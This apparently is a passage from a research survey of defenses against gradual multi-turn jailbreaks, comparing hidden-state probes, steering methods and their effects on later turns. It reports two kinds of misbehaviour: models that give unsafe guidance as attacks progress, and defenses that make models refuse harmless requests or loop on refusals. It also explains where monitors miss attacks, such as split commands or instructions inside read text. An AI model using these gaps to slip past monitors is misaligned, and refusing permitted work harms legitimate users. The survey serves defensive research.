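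Some text monitors are also fast. Recast adds about 48 milliseconds per turn, or 1.4% of the time the model takes to reply, and DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds. A probe would therefore need to be more accurate than these monitors to be worth using instead. It might be, since it draws on a large model's language understanding, while Recast and DeepContext depend on small encoders.

According to the argument from interpretation, hidden states can add information because two models can react differently to the same transcript. A text monitor with no information about either model gives both the same score, whereas a probe can detect that one is about to comply. A text classifier can partly make up for this if it learns from labeled examples of the target's behavior, as Raghav's did. Hidden states should be most useful when the request is hard to read from outside, for example when the attacker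 has encoded it and the target has decoded it. They may not help even then, since requests hidden in code barely registered in the directions that Chua and colleagues measured at the prompt.

A probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that builds on a closed model through an ordinary API cannot use one, although the model's developer can. Each new model needs its own probe, and an update to a model can make its probe out of date. Attackers can also evade detectors that read activations.

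Text monitors are easier to move between models than hidden-state probes. Hu, Robey and Liu trained their filter on conversations with GPT-3.5, yet it lowered Crescendo's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 21.5% to 12.0%. They needed no access to either model's internals.

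## Steering the model once risk is detected

A text monitor can block a reply or ask the model for another one, but a defense with access to hidden states can also change the reply as the model writes it. In the simplest version, which *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) calls probe-gated steering, a probe reads one layer, and the defense adds a refusal vector at a later layer if the probe's score is above 0.3. The vector has the same strength for every flagged input, whether the model was about to refuse anyway or was fully complying with the attack.

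Four newer methods adapt the intervention to the situation. Agent MechSuits searches for a suitable strength each time its probe fires. Constitutional adapters and activation capping calculate at each token how much to change. ReDiR computes new vectors from the whole history before every action. Of the four papers, only the one on constitutional adapters reports a test against Crescendo.

### A probe and a search for the right strength

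*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete loop of detection and steering for command-line agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by writing commands for a computer. At each step, the agent writes a short thought and one action, usually a command. The computer runs the command, and the output is added to the history. A step resembles a turn in a conversation, except that most of the new input comes from the computer rather than a user.

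The experiment used 98 malicious and 96 benign tasks, run on agents built from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The aim of a malicious task is usually stated at the start, so these tasks aren't gradual jailbreaks, although a harmful command may come only after several preparatory ones.

Before each action, a linear probe reads the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer. The researchers labeled every step of a benign task as benign. In the malicious tasks, they labeled the steps that carry out the attack as harmful and the steps where the agent refuses as benign, and left out the other steps. They also wrote benign steps that resemble malicious commands in form, and they kept the training and test tasks separate.

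The probe classified 99.15% of test steps correctly for Llama, 97.46% for Qwen and 95.35% for Gemma, an average of 97.32%. The Gemma figure is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of its 86 test steps were benign, so labeling every step benign would have scored 83.7%. The best text-based detector for each model scored between 89.5% and 96.2%. These detectors had the advantage of reading the finished command, but the probe was trained on labeled steps from the same collection, which favored it.

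Luo and colleagues also applied the probe to the step just before each harmful one. It fired on 12 of 13 such steps for Llama and 30 of 31 for Qwen. But harm followed every one of these steps, so a detector that always fired would have scored 100%. The malicious task is also in the model's input from the beginning, so the probe may be detecting that task instead of predicting the next command.

When the probe fires, the defense changes only ten of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state. The probe has one set of weights for harmful steps (W₁) and one for benign steps (W₀), and each dimension k gets a score:

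score of dimension k = |W₁ₖ − W₀ₖ|

The steering vector v is 1 in the ten dimensions with the highest scores and 0 everywhere else. The defense adds αv at every position of the input, so it changes how the model represents the whole conversation history.

The absolute value discards the sign of each difference. Suppose two of the selected dimensions have differences of 0.9 and −0.8. Adding 1 to the hidden state in both dimensions raises the probe's harm score by 0.9 through the first and lowers it by 0.8 through the second, so the changes almost cancel. Steering along v therefore does not necessarily move the hidden state to the benign side of the probe. Luo and colleagues compared adding and subtracting v on a few training examples and chose addition because it led to refusals more consistently.

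To set α, the defense uses a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a judge. The agent first writes its action without steering. The judge then proposes different values of α, reads the action that each one produces, and scores its safety s and usefulness u from 0 to 10. The defense keeps the action with the highest value of

0.6s + 0.4u

To illustrate with invented scores, a clean refusal scoring 10 and 6 would get 8.4, while a successful attack scoring 1 and 9 would get 4.2. The search took about eight tries per flagged step. The best steering strength averaged 1.6 on Llama, 7.9 on Qwen and 59.0 on Gemma, so a value that suits one model may be useless on another.

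### What the search contributes

To test steering, the researchers took the first harmful step of each malicious test task and had the agent write that step again. The average attack success rate fell from 85.99% to 13.36%. The paper's introduction calls this a reduction "by 72.63%", but that figure is in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 84%.

The samples were small, at about 42 steps for Llama, 23 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma, judging by the percentages. Each test also ended after one step, so it shows whether steering can stop a known harmful action but not what the agent does next.

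Steering also increased the share of outputs that repeated themselves or broke off mid-sentence, from 2.24% to 18.54% on average. The next table compares the default method with variants that use the same search by the judge.

| What the defense changes | Llama: attack success | Llama: damaged output | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: damaged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 2.4% | 91.3% | 4.3% |
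| Top 10 dimensions (default) | 16.7% | 28.3% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| Top 10, last token only | 26.2% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| Top 5 dimensions | 64.3% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Top 15 dimensions | 59.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 10 random dimensions | 26.2% | 14.3% | 26.1% | 4.3% |
| A random direction | 40.0% | 5.0% | 30.4% | 13.0% |

The random variants achieved between 59% and 83% of the default method's reduction. A random direction combined with the search did better than RepE, an established steering method, which left attack success at 42.9% on Llama and 73.9% on Qwen. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in several ways and having a capable judge pick the safest result. The researchers did not test the judge without steering, for example by having it choose among eight ordinary samples from the agent.

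The probe's dimensions do help, especially on Qwen, but on Llama the result depends heavily on using exactly ten, and there is no obvious reason five or fifteen should work so much worse. Steering only the last token looks like a better compromise on Llama, since it avoids nearly all the damaged output. It also leaves the stored results for earlier tokens unchanged, which may matter on later turns.

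One test used a fixed steering strength rather than an α chosen using the judge. The researchers subtracted the vector at steps where the agent had refused. Llama then acted harmfully in all 16 cases and Gemma in 63% of 27 cases. This is better evidence that the direction itself affects refusal, although a random vector might also have disrupted some of the refusals.

Luo and colleagues tested the full loop over whole sessions only on benign tasks. When they reran the tasks that each agent had completed without protection, the protected agents still completed 95.7% on Llama, 91.3% on Qwen and 93.2% on Gemma.

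The probe did not fire reliably when the malicious instruction came from text the agent read during a benign task. When the researchers turned on the steering manually, attack success on Qwen fell from 86.7% to 6.7%, so the weak part of the defense in this test was the trigger. A gradual jailbreak could also fail to set off the probe, because it too begins with a harmless request.

### A gate at every token

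Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, describe steering that needs no separate trigger. At each token and in each layer, the method calculates how much of a vector to add:

h' = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method adds 2αv if w·h + b is 2 and nothing if it is −1. The expression w·h + b has the same form as a linear probe, so each layer in effect has its own probe connected to its own steering vector.

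Unlike a harm probe, this gate is trained without labeled attacks. Its training data is about 18,000 documents that Claude Opus 5 wrote based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Most are stories about AI characters who act well, and some are conversations in which an assistant gives advice on difficult choices. Training adjusts w, b and v to make these documents more likely and leaves the model itself unchanged. This process doesn't specifically train the gate to open for harmful requests, so a developer could not assume that its value measures risk.

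Training on such documents also teaches the model their style and format. To remove this effect, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second set of gates and vectors on documents about careful work in areas such as cooking and home repair. They then subtracted what the second set would add from what the first would add:

h' = h + α[f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

Here f_C(h) is the addition learned from the constitution, and f_K(h) is the addition learned from the control documents. If these are (3, 1) and (2, 0) at some token, then at α = 1 the method adds their difference, (1, 1), which cancels the part they share.

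The control additions made the model easier to jailbreak in most single-prompt tests, but applying them alone with the opposite sign also made it easier to jailbreak. Subtracting them therefore does not help merely by reversing the harm they cause. The benefit appears only when the subtraction is combined with the additions being tested.

Lowet and Kurzeja built a second version that makes a small change to the model's weights, known as a LoRA, instead of changing its activations. It uses the same documents and subtraction, and a developer can adjust its strength in the same way.

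Both versions were tested on Qwen3.5 4B. The Crescendo attack had ten turns and up to ten retries. The table gives attack success rates calculated from the reported gains. For defenses that were trained, the rates are averages over three training runs.

| Defense | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Refusal vector | 90.9% | 88.1% |
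| ReLU steering, constitution only | 86.3% | 76.4% |
| LoRA, constitution only | 88.6% | 77.0% |
| ReLU steering, control subtracted | 83.9% | 51.0% |
| LoRA, control subtracted | 75.3% | 58.8% |

The paper reports gains of about 15 percentage points without the subtraction and 30 with it, averaged over the two attacks. The gain against Crescendo alone was smaller, and even the best defense in the table let three-quarters of Crescendo attacks through. Results also varied between training runs. ReLU steering lowered Crescendo's success rate by 3.5 points in one run and 28.2 in another.

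The refusal vector did worse, lowering the success rates by 8.3 and 6.9 points. The researchers had derived it from single harmful and harmless prompts, and it was nearly perpendicular to the directions that ReLU steering learned. Directions learned from single prompts have also detected gradual attacks less reliably than those learned from multi-turn conversations, so developers should be cautious about using them for detection or steering.

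The better protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja report an increase of 10 to 18 points, about the same as for the refusal vector. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 5% to about 25% with the control subtracted. For both versions, the training run that stopped the most Crescendo attacks also raised the XSTest refusal rate the most, by more than 31 points.

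ReLU steering with the control subtracted lowered accuracy by 7 to 18 points on a tool-calling test and by 6 to 10 points on a coding test. The LoRA version lowered accuracy on the coding test by about 20 points. The refusal vector lowered it by less than two points on either test.

On multi-turn attacks, the LoRA version gave a better trade-off between protection and refusals than the refusal vector at every strength tested, from α = 0.5 to α = 1.25. ReLU steering protected better than the refusal vector only at α = 1 or higher, where it also refused more harmless requests.

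Another test placed a jailbreak after as many as 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses. As the input grew, safety instructions at the start gradually lost their effect, and eventually the model did worse with them than with no instructions. Steering at every token continued to work. The test used a single attack message rather than a conversation, but it suggests that steering may lose less of its effect than instructions do as the input grows.

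Lowet and Kurzeja propose that a monitor could raise α when a session looks suspicious, though they did not test this. The possible benefit can be roughly estimated from Kulkarni's best combined result, which caught 89.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of benign conversations. If α were zero until a monitor with those rates flagged a session, the LoRA version would lower Crescendo's success rate by about 21 points instead of 24, and 97.6% of benign conversations would have no side effects. This estimate assumes that every correct flag comes before the harmful reply, which is optimistic given the short lead times Kulkarni measured.

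### Keeping the model close to its usual persona

Activation capping also changes hidden states only when they cross a limit. It is based on the idea that a model behaves worse when it stops acting as the helpful assistant it was trained to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

They had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

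axis = average hidden state as the assistant − average hidden state in other roles

The higher a hidden state's projection on this axis, the more it resembles the assistant rather than the other characters. To see how the projection changes during a conversation, the researchers had the models talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI.

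The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A projection on this axis therefore mostly reflects what the user has just asked, rather than drift that accumulates steadily over the conversation.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether position on the axis predicts harm. They had the model take on a role in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant end. The axis therefore measures role play, which is related to harm, rather than harmfulness itself.

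Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the research, notes that constantly steering toward the assistant could reduce a model's capabilities. Activation capping instead sets a minimum value τ for the projection:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 2. A hidden state with a projection of 0.5 gives min(−1.5, 0) = −1.5, so the method adds 1.5v and raises the projection to 2. A hidden state with a projection of 3 gives min(1, 0) = 0 and stays the same. The correction always equals the shortfall below τ, so there is no separate steering strength to choose.

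The researchers applied this rule at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ near the average projection of a normal assistant reply. If normal replies are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would fall below τ and receive a small correction, so the cap would act in ordinary conversations as well as unusual ones.

In tests with 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in relative terms. These jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would agree to the harmful request, and they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three unprotected models. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the layers and τ partly based on results from these same tests, so performance on new material may be somewhat lower.

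The jailbreaks in that test were single prompts. Lu and colleagues also replayed a few longer recorded conversations with the same user messages and the cap switched on. In one, Qwen had accepted the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading. With the cap, it still played the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In others, the capped models stopped encouraging a user's delusions or isolation and suggested contact with other people.

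These replays are encouraging, but a real attacker would respond to the changed replies. The method may also have little effect on attacks that don't use role play. Requests for technical explanations, practical instructions and edits kept the models near the assistant end, and an attack like Crescendo can consist largely of such requests. In the insider-trading conversation, a series of ordinary questions even brought the uncapped model back to its usual range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

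A single threshold may also not suit a service used in many languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracts the axis separately for each language and adjusts the steering strength to the typical size of that language's hidden states.

### Recomputing the signal before every action

Constitutional adapters and activation capping respond to each token's current hidden state, so earlier turns affect them only through that state. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead trained ReDiR, the defense in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, to combine evidence from the whole conversation history.

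It is designed for agents that use tools, where an attacker can split a harmful action into harmless-looking parts. For example, the attacker might ask for two small pieces of code in separate turns and then ask the agent to run them together, which completes a destructive command. As in Crescendo, the harm isn't apparent from the last message alone.

ReDiR works in two passes before each action:

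1. A lightly modified version of the model reads the full history, followed by eight learned vectors. Its hidden states at those eight positions become a summary of the risk.
2. The original model reads the same history with the summary attached to the end, and writes its next action.

The summary consists of eight vectors that the model processes like extra tokens, but they correspond to no words and never appear in the conversation. This changes the model's input instead of adding a vector to its hidden states. The effect is similar because the model's later computation depends on the eight vectors. ReDiR has no probe score or threshold, so the summary must not change the model's behavior when the history is harmless.

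To create training examples, Dai and colleagues described each hidden harmful task to the model openly and recorded its refusal. They then trained the first pass to produce the same refusal when the model was given only the divided version. This extends the model's existing ability to recognize an open request to a disguised one. Refusals written by other models worked less well. On 30 harmful tasks, attack success was 0% when Qwen3.5 9B was trained on its own refusals and 36.7% when it was trained on those of Kimi K2.5.

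The researchers also trained the summary to leave the model's predictions on benign histories almost unchanged. All the harmful training examples came from 55 tasks involving files.

| Model | Attack success, all 365 tasks: without / with ReDiR | Attack success, 295 tasks with unfamiliar tools: without / with ReDiR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.2% / 5.5% | 59.0% / 6.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 48.2% / 0.0% | 41.0% / 0.0% |
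| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.8% / 7.9% | 63.4% / 6.8% |

The last column is the better test, because the full set includes the tasks used for training. Its results indicate that the method learned something more general than how to recognize dangerous file operations. However, the unfamiliar tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks and divided requests in the same ways.

ReDiR gave much weaker protection on AgentDojo, a benchmark where the malicious instructions come from material the agent reads. It lowered attack success from 20.7% to 13.1% on Qwen, from 17.1% to 11.8% on Ministral and from 4.1% to 3.5% on Gemma. The probe in Agent MechSuits also performed worse when the source of the harmful instruction changed, so neither method appears to have learned a fully general sign of harm.

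ReDiR caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 benign tasks, though with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 6%. The extra pass increased the time per action by 16% to 24% but added only a few megabytes of memory, because both passes use the same copy of the model. Harmful tasks finished sooner with the defense, but only because the agent stopped early.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could dilute the evidence by inserting up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one. Across 30 tasks, the overall attack success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10.0%. Successes rose from zero to two or three in the ten file tasks and fell from two to zero in the other twenty, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend. The test also used a fixed list of requests, whereas a determined attacker could look for wording that changes the summary.

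### What each method changes and costs

| Method | What it reads | When it acts | What it changes | Main measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent MechSuits | The last token of the history, in one layer | When the probe flags a step | Ten numbers in one layer, at every input position | About eight tries per flagged step; 18.5% of steered outputs damaged |
| Constitutional adapters (ReLU version) | Each token, in every layer | At every token, by a varying amount | Hidden states in every layer | 10 to 18 points more refusals; lower coding and tool-use scores |
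| Activation capping | Each token's position on the Assistant Axis | When the position falls below a minimum | That position, in 8 or 16 layers | No overall loss on four benchmarks |
| ReDiR | The whole history, in a separate pass | Before every action | Eight vectors at the end of the input | 16% to 24% more time per action |

The success rates of these methods are not comparable. ReDiR's results look far better than those of constitutional adapters, but the two were tested against different attacks. An agent can also stop an attack by ending the task, while a chatbot in a Crescendo conversation has to keep answering without completing the harmful content.

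Constitutional adapters affect every user, so even a small loss of quality matters when attacks are rare. Agent MechSuits affects only flagged steps, so a slower, rougher intervention is more acceptable. Eight extra attempts would still noticeably delay an innocent user, and the service would also have to pay for the judge.

The judge does give Agent MechSuits one advantage over the methods that apply a fixed vector and send the result unchecked. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same vector can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Because the judge checks the output, Agent MechSuits would detect if steering had made the reply worse and could try another strength.

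ReDiR comes closest to the problem of gradual jailbreaks because it is trained on requests whose parts are harmless by themselves. Its training examples come from the moment after the final request, when the history already contains everything needed to recognize the attack, so it may work better as a last check before a harmful action than as an early warning. The same approach could in principle be used in ordinary conversation, but the harmful result there is text that may build up over several replies, with no single action to prevent.

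## How steering late in a conversation affects later turns

Steering one reply can affect later turns in three ways. The steered reply stays in the conversation as text, which the model reads at every later turn. If the server keeps the key-value cache between turns, the cache also retains keys and values computed while the steering vector was active. These changes can then affect the probe's score, which is used to decide whether to steer again.

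As of December 2026, no published study appears to have steered a model toward safety for one turn, stopped, and then measured the safety, helpfulness and coherence of later turns. The closest experiments either track a leftover effect in the cache, steer constantly for many turns, or study refusals that the model produced without steering.

### What remains after a steer at turn 6

At each layer, the model uses the vector x at each token position to compute a key and a value:

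key = W_K·x

value = W_V·x

A later token compares itself with the stored keys, gives each earlier position j a weight aⱼ, and receives the weighted sum of the values:

attention output = Σⱼ aⱼ·valueⱼ

The cache holds these keys and values for every earlier position.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a defense adds a refusal vector to the output of layer 15 at all 100 tokens of the sixth reply. The text before that reply occupies 1,050 positions. The defense then switches off, and the user's seventh message takes up the next 50 positions. The table shows where the stored keys and values differ from those the model would compute if it processed the same text from scratch without steering.

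| Positions | Text | Layers 1–15 | Layer 16 | Layers 17–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,050 | Turns 1–5 and the sixth user message | Same | Same | Same |
| 1,051–1,150 | Steered sixth reply | Same | Different | Different |
| 1,151–1,200 | Seventh user message | Same | Same | Different |

Steering changes the reply's activations from layer 16 upward, because layer 16 is the first to receive the vector. If a token in the seventh message places 20% of its layer-16 attention on the steered reply, it receives about a fifth of the average change in the reply's values. Steering also changes the reply's keys, which can raise or lower that 20%.

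The last row differs even though steering was off when the model processed the seventh message. That message's tokens attended to the altered entries at layer 16, so their own keys and values change from layer 17 upward. The model will also attend to these at turn 8. A defense that steers at every input position, as Agent MechSuits does, would also change the first row if the server kept the results.

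Reprocessing the history from scratch removes all the differences in the table, but the text produced under steering still affects later turns. If steering turned an explanation into a refusal, that refusal is in the context at turn 7 whether or not the history is reprocessed. A server that sometimes drops its cache, for instance after a long pause, must then reprocess the history, so it could continue two identical transcripts differently.

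### How the trigger can misread turn 7

In this example, the cache cannot affect a probe that reads the output of layer 15 or below at turn 7. A probe in a later layer may pick up some of the old steering vector. If the leftover amount is δ, a linear probe's score before the sigmoid becomes

w·(h + δv) + b = (w·h + b) + δ(w·v)

Suppose the raw score would be 0.5 without the leftover effect of earlier steering, δ(w·v). The sigmoid turns that score into 0.62, and steering triggers when the result is above 0.5. If δ(w·v) is −1, the result falls to 0.38 and steering stops, although the user is still pursuing the same goal. If the seventh message is harmless and would have produced 0.38, a leftover of +1 raises the result to 0.62 and steering continues. Steering could then keep triggering itself, because each steered reply raises the next score.

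A refusal vector could plausibly raise a harm score in this way, because Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in some layers. Reading the probe at or below the steering layer, as probe-gated steering already does, avoids the problem.

The text of the steered reply can distort a probe's score at any layer. A refusal followed by a polite question may lower the score because it resembles an ordinary conversation, while a refusal that names the dangerous subject may raise it. A trajectory probe could also score the sudden change from compliance to refusal as suspicious, and the jump would remain in its cumulative drift for the rest of the conversation.

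Steering can still stop early if it depends on a running total. In the earlier CUSUM example, one more turn with a risk score of 0.02 would lower the total from 4.6 to 3.7, below the alarm level of 4. If steering were on only while the total was above that level, this single harmless message would switch it off.

### Evidence that a past steer lingers in the cache

The best evidence comes from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can detect changes to their own activations. The researchers fixed the text of the first exchange so that steering could not change it. While a 64-layer Qwen model computed the cache for that exchange, they added a vector for a concept, such as love or bread, to layers 21–42. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept.

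With a document explaining how this might be possible, the probability of a "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.3% and 0.2%. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the cache. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depended on the vector's content.

Some answers to unrelated questions changed too. Answers to plain factual questions changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, and answers on matters of opinion by at most 8.0. Answers to questions with a common misconception, such as whether snakes have eyelids, changed by up to 25.8 points. Earlier steering might therefore have little effect on clear requests and more effect where the model is unsure, as it often is with borderline requests.

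The effect was also much stronger inside the model than in its answers. In word probabilities decoded from intermediate hidden states, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58–62, then fell in the last few layers. A probe in those layers could therefore be strongly affected even if the model's replies look normal. The study used topics and emotions rather than refusal and measured single-word answers, so it doesn't show whether steering toward safety would make the next reply safer.

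Other researchers have edited the cache on purpose. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let a model process a prompt and then changed the stored keys and values at one token position, in every layer:

new key = key + c_k·S_k

new value = value + c_v·S_v

S_k and S_v are average differences between prompts whose worked examples include reasoning steps and prompts whose examples give only answers. The constants c_k and c_v set the strength. After this single edit, the model wrote its reply without further steering and tended to reason more explicitly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.6% on a set of science questions but fell from 76.3% to 75.8% on grade-school mathematics. A change at one position can therefore influence a whole reply, but the experiment did not continue to a second turn.

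Editing a cache directly can also cause damage that ordinary steering wouldn't. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), adding vectors to both keys and values cut coherence to 27%. Many models rotate each key by an amount that depends on its position, so keys taken from different positions do not add up properly. *Knowledge Packs* avoided this by editing only the values, and doing so in the middle third of the layers was enough for the full effect. Steering the hidden state changes a key before the rotation, so the changes it leaves in the cache should not be garbled in the same way.

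Subtracting a steering vector afterwards may not easily undo its effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one within a single pass. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the steering effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, from about layer 22 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama. By then the model had converted the added vector into other changes. A defense that subtracted the vector from a stored history would probably leave some of those changes behind, so reprocessing the text is more reliable.

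Clearing the cache could have its own side effect, because the model would then read a refusal without the internal states that produced it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, suggests that those states can affect whether a model treats its earlier output as intended. The researchers put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply, and in the next turn Claude described it as an accident. When they also injected a vector for that word into the activations before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended.

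When the model rereads a steered refusal without the altered cache, the refusal resembles such inserted text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models sometimes disown replies they did not write or return to the answer they would normally give. They were more likely to return to it when the inserted reply conflicted with their preferences. A model that would have complied with the attack at turn 6 without steering might therefore comply at turn 7, once the altered cache is gone. Neither study tested this with a safety steer.

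In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that stores guidance outside the visible transcript, as extra keys and values that selected layers can attend to, so that a developer can change it during a conversation. They tested a change of style in 204 cases, at 5, 16 or 24 turns, and scored each reply by its match with the new style minus its match with the old one.

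| Method | Qwen3 30B: all lengths | Qwen3 30B: 24 turns | Llama 3.1 8B: all lengths | Llama 3.1 8B: 24 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.438 | 0.344 | 1.178 | 0.964 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.526 | 0.497 | 1.554 | 1.380 |
| Separate key-value store | 0.816 | 0.651 | 1.516 | 1.344 |

Every method did worse at 24 turns than on average, which suggests that a long history in the old style makes the style harder to change. The separate store scored highest on Qwen, but its response quality was somewhat lower than that of ordinary steering (7.75 compared with 8.44). Removing the store also wouldn't remove all of its effects, because replies written while it was attached have altered keys and values that remain in the main cache.

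### Constant steering over 20 turns

The longest relevant test kept the steering on throughout. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 8B toward five topics, including islands and mathematics. They generated 30 conversations of 20 turns with each method, keeping the cache and asking the same series of follow-up questions. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the topic and whether it was fluent.

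Ordinary steering used a difference of averages, like the refusal direction. Such a vector can include incidental features of its training examples, such as their style or length, and steering adds those features to every token. Contrastive covariance steering tries to remove them:

v = P(μ_target − μ_all)

Here μ_target is the average hidden state for the target topic, and μ_all is the mean of the averages for all topics. The projection P keeps the directions in which examples of the target topic vary more than examples of the other topics.

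The table gives averages for the first and last three turns.

| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

Ordinary steering kept influencing the topic, but the language broke down into repetition. With a system prompt, replies stayed fluent but gradually dropped the topic. A developer who checked only whether steering still had its intended effect would have missed the repetition.

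Repetition could build up through both the text and the cache. If a reply contains a loop, that loop becomes part of the input for the next turn, while the vector still pushes in the same direction. Belitsky and colleagues describe a similar build-up within a single reply, where changes carry into higher layers and later tokens as steering keeps adding more. Xenos and colleagues did not repeat the test with the history reprocessed from scratch, so the decline cannot be attributed to the cache alone.

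Stronger steering seems to make later replies more repetitive. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods on Llama 3.3 70B. When steering against dismissive behavior, a constant push raised the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply from about 4% to 18% by turn 9. The other two methods moved the hidden states much less, and repetition rose less with one and stayed stable with the other. With steering against dishonesty, repetition stayed below 5% for all three methods, so the damage also depends on the behavior being steered against.

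These results are a reason not to leave a strong vector on indefinitely. They do not show what happens after a single steered refusal, which adds far less altered text to the history. The methods also steered toward a topic or trait, and ordinary steering already produced poor replies in the first few turns. Lu and colleagues likewise kept activation capping available at every turn when they replayed conversations.

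### What a refusal does to the rest of the dialogue

A refusal earlier in the conversation might make the model more cautious, or it might have little effect on how the model responds to a reworded request. The effect depends on the model and on what the user asks next.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models with 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution. When a model had just refused a request on an unrelated subject, compliance fell significantly on five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points. It rose by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Claude Opus 4.5.

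The models diverged even more after refusing a larger version of the same request. Compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Opus 5 and fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But no model became significantly more compliant after a refusal when the requests came from public benchmarks, which mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Opus 5's compliance on those requests was 13.3 points lower. This is mildly reassuring for a defense, although Jordan left openly harmful requests out of the multi-turn tests.

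Jordan also cites a 2025 red-teaming study in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. Part of that difference is probably due to the requests themselves, since the model may be more likely to keep refusing the kinds of requests it refuses immediately.

A safe first reply gave much less protection in a medical test. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious condition announces a plan to treat it without a doctor. The user then asks two follow-up questions that pursue the same plan in another form, such as what doctors usually prescribe. Eight models answered every conversation, each with its own earlier replies in the history. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave usable guidance, such as a drug or a dose.

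| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| All eight models | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |

Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later became unsafe, mostly at the next turn. A defense that steered only the first reply could easily face the same problem, because the user's plan would not have changed.

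Some conversations also became safe again without steering. Of the 2,521 replies that were unsafe at turn 2, 495 (about one in five) were followed by a safe one. Some of this recovery may come from a different mix of questions at turn 3 rather than from the models. At turn 2 of conversations that started safely, 79.9% of replies to questions about what other people take were unsafe, compared with 21.5% of replies to questions about obtaining a drug. A later safe reply also doesn't protect a user who has already received the dose.

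Repeated refusals are a problem for legitimate users. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,980 simulated conversations on emotionally or ethically difficult subjects. One recurring failure was "refusal looping", where the model repeats the same refusal while the user continues to explain or object. The researchers call the result an interactional dead end and suggest acknowledging the user's position, explaining the boundary in context and offering another way forward.

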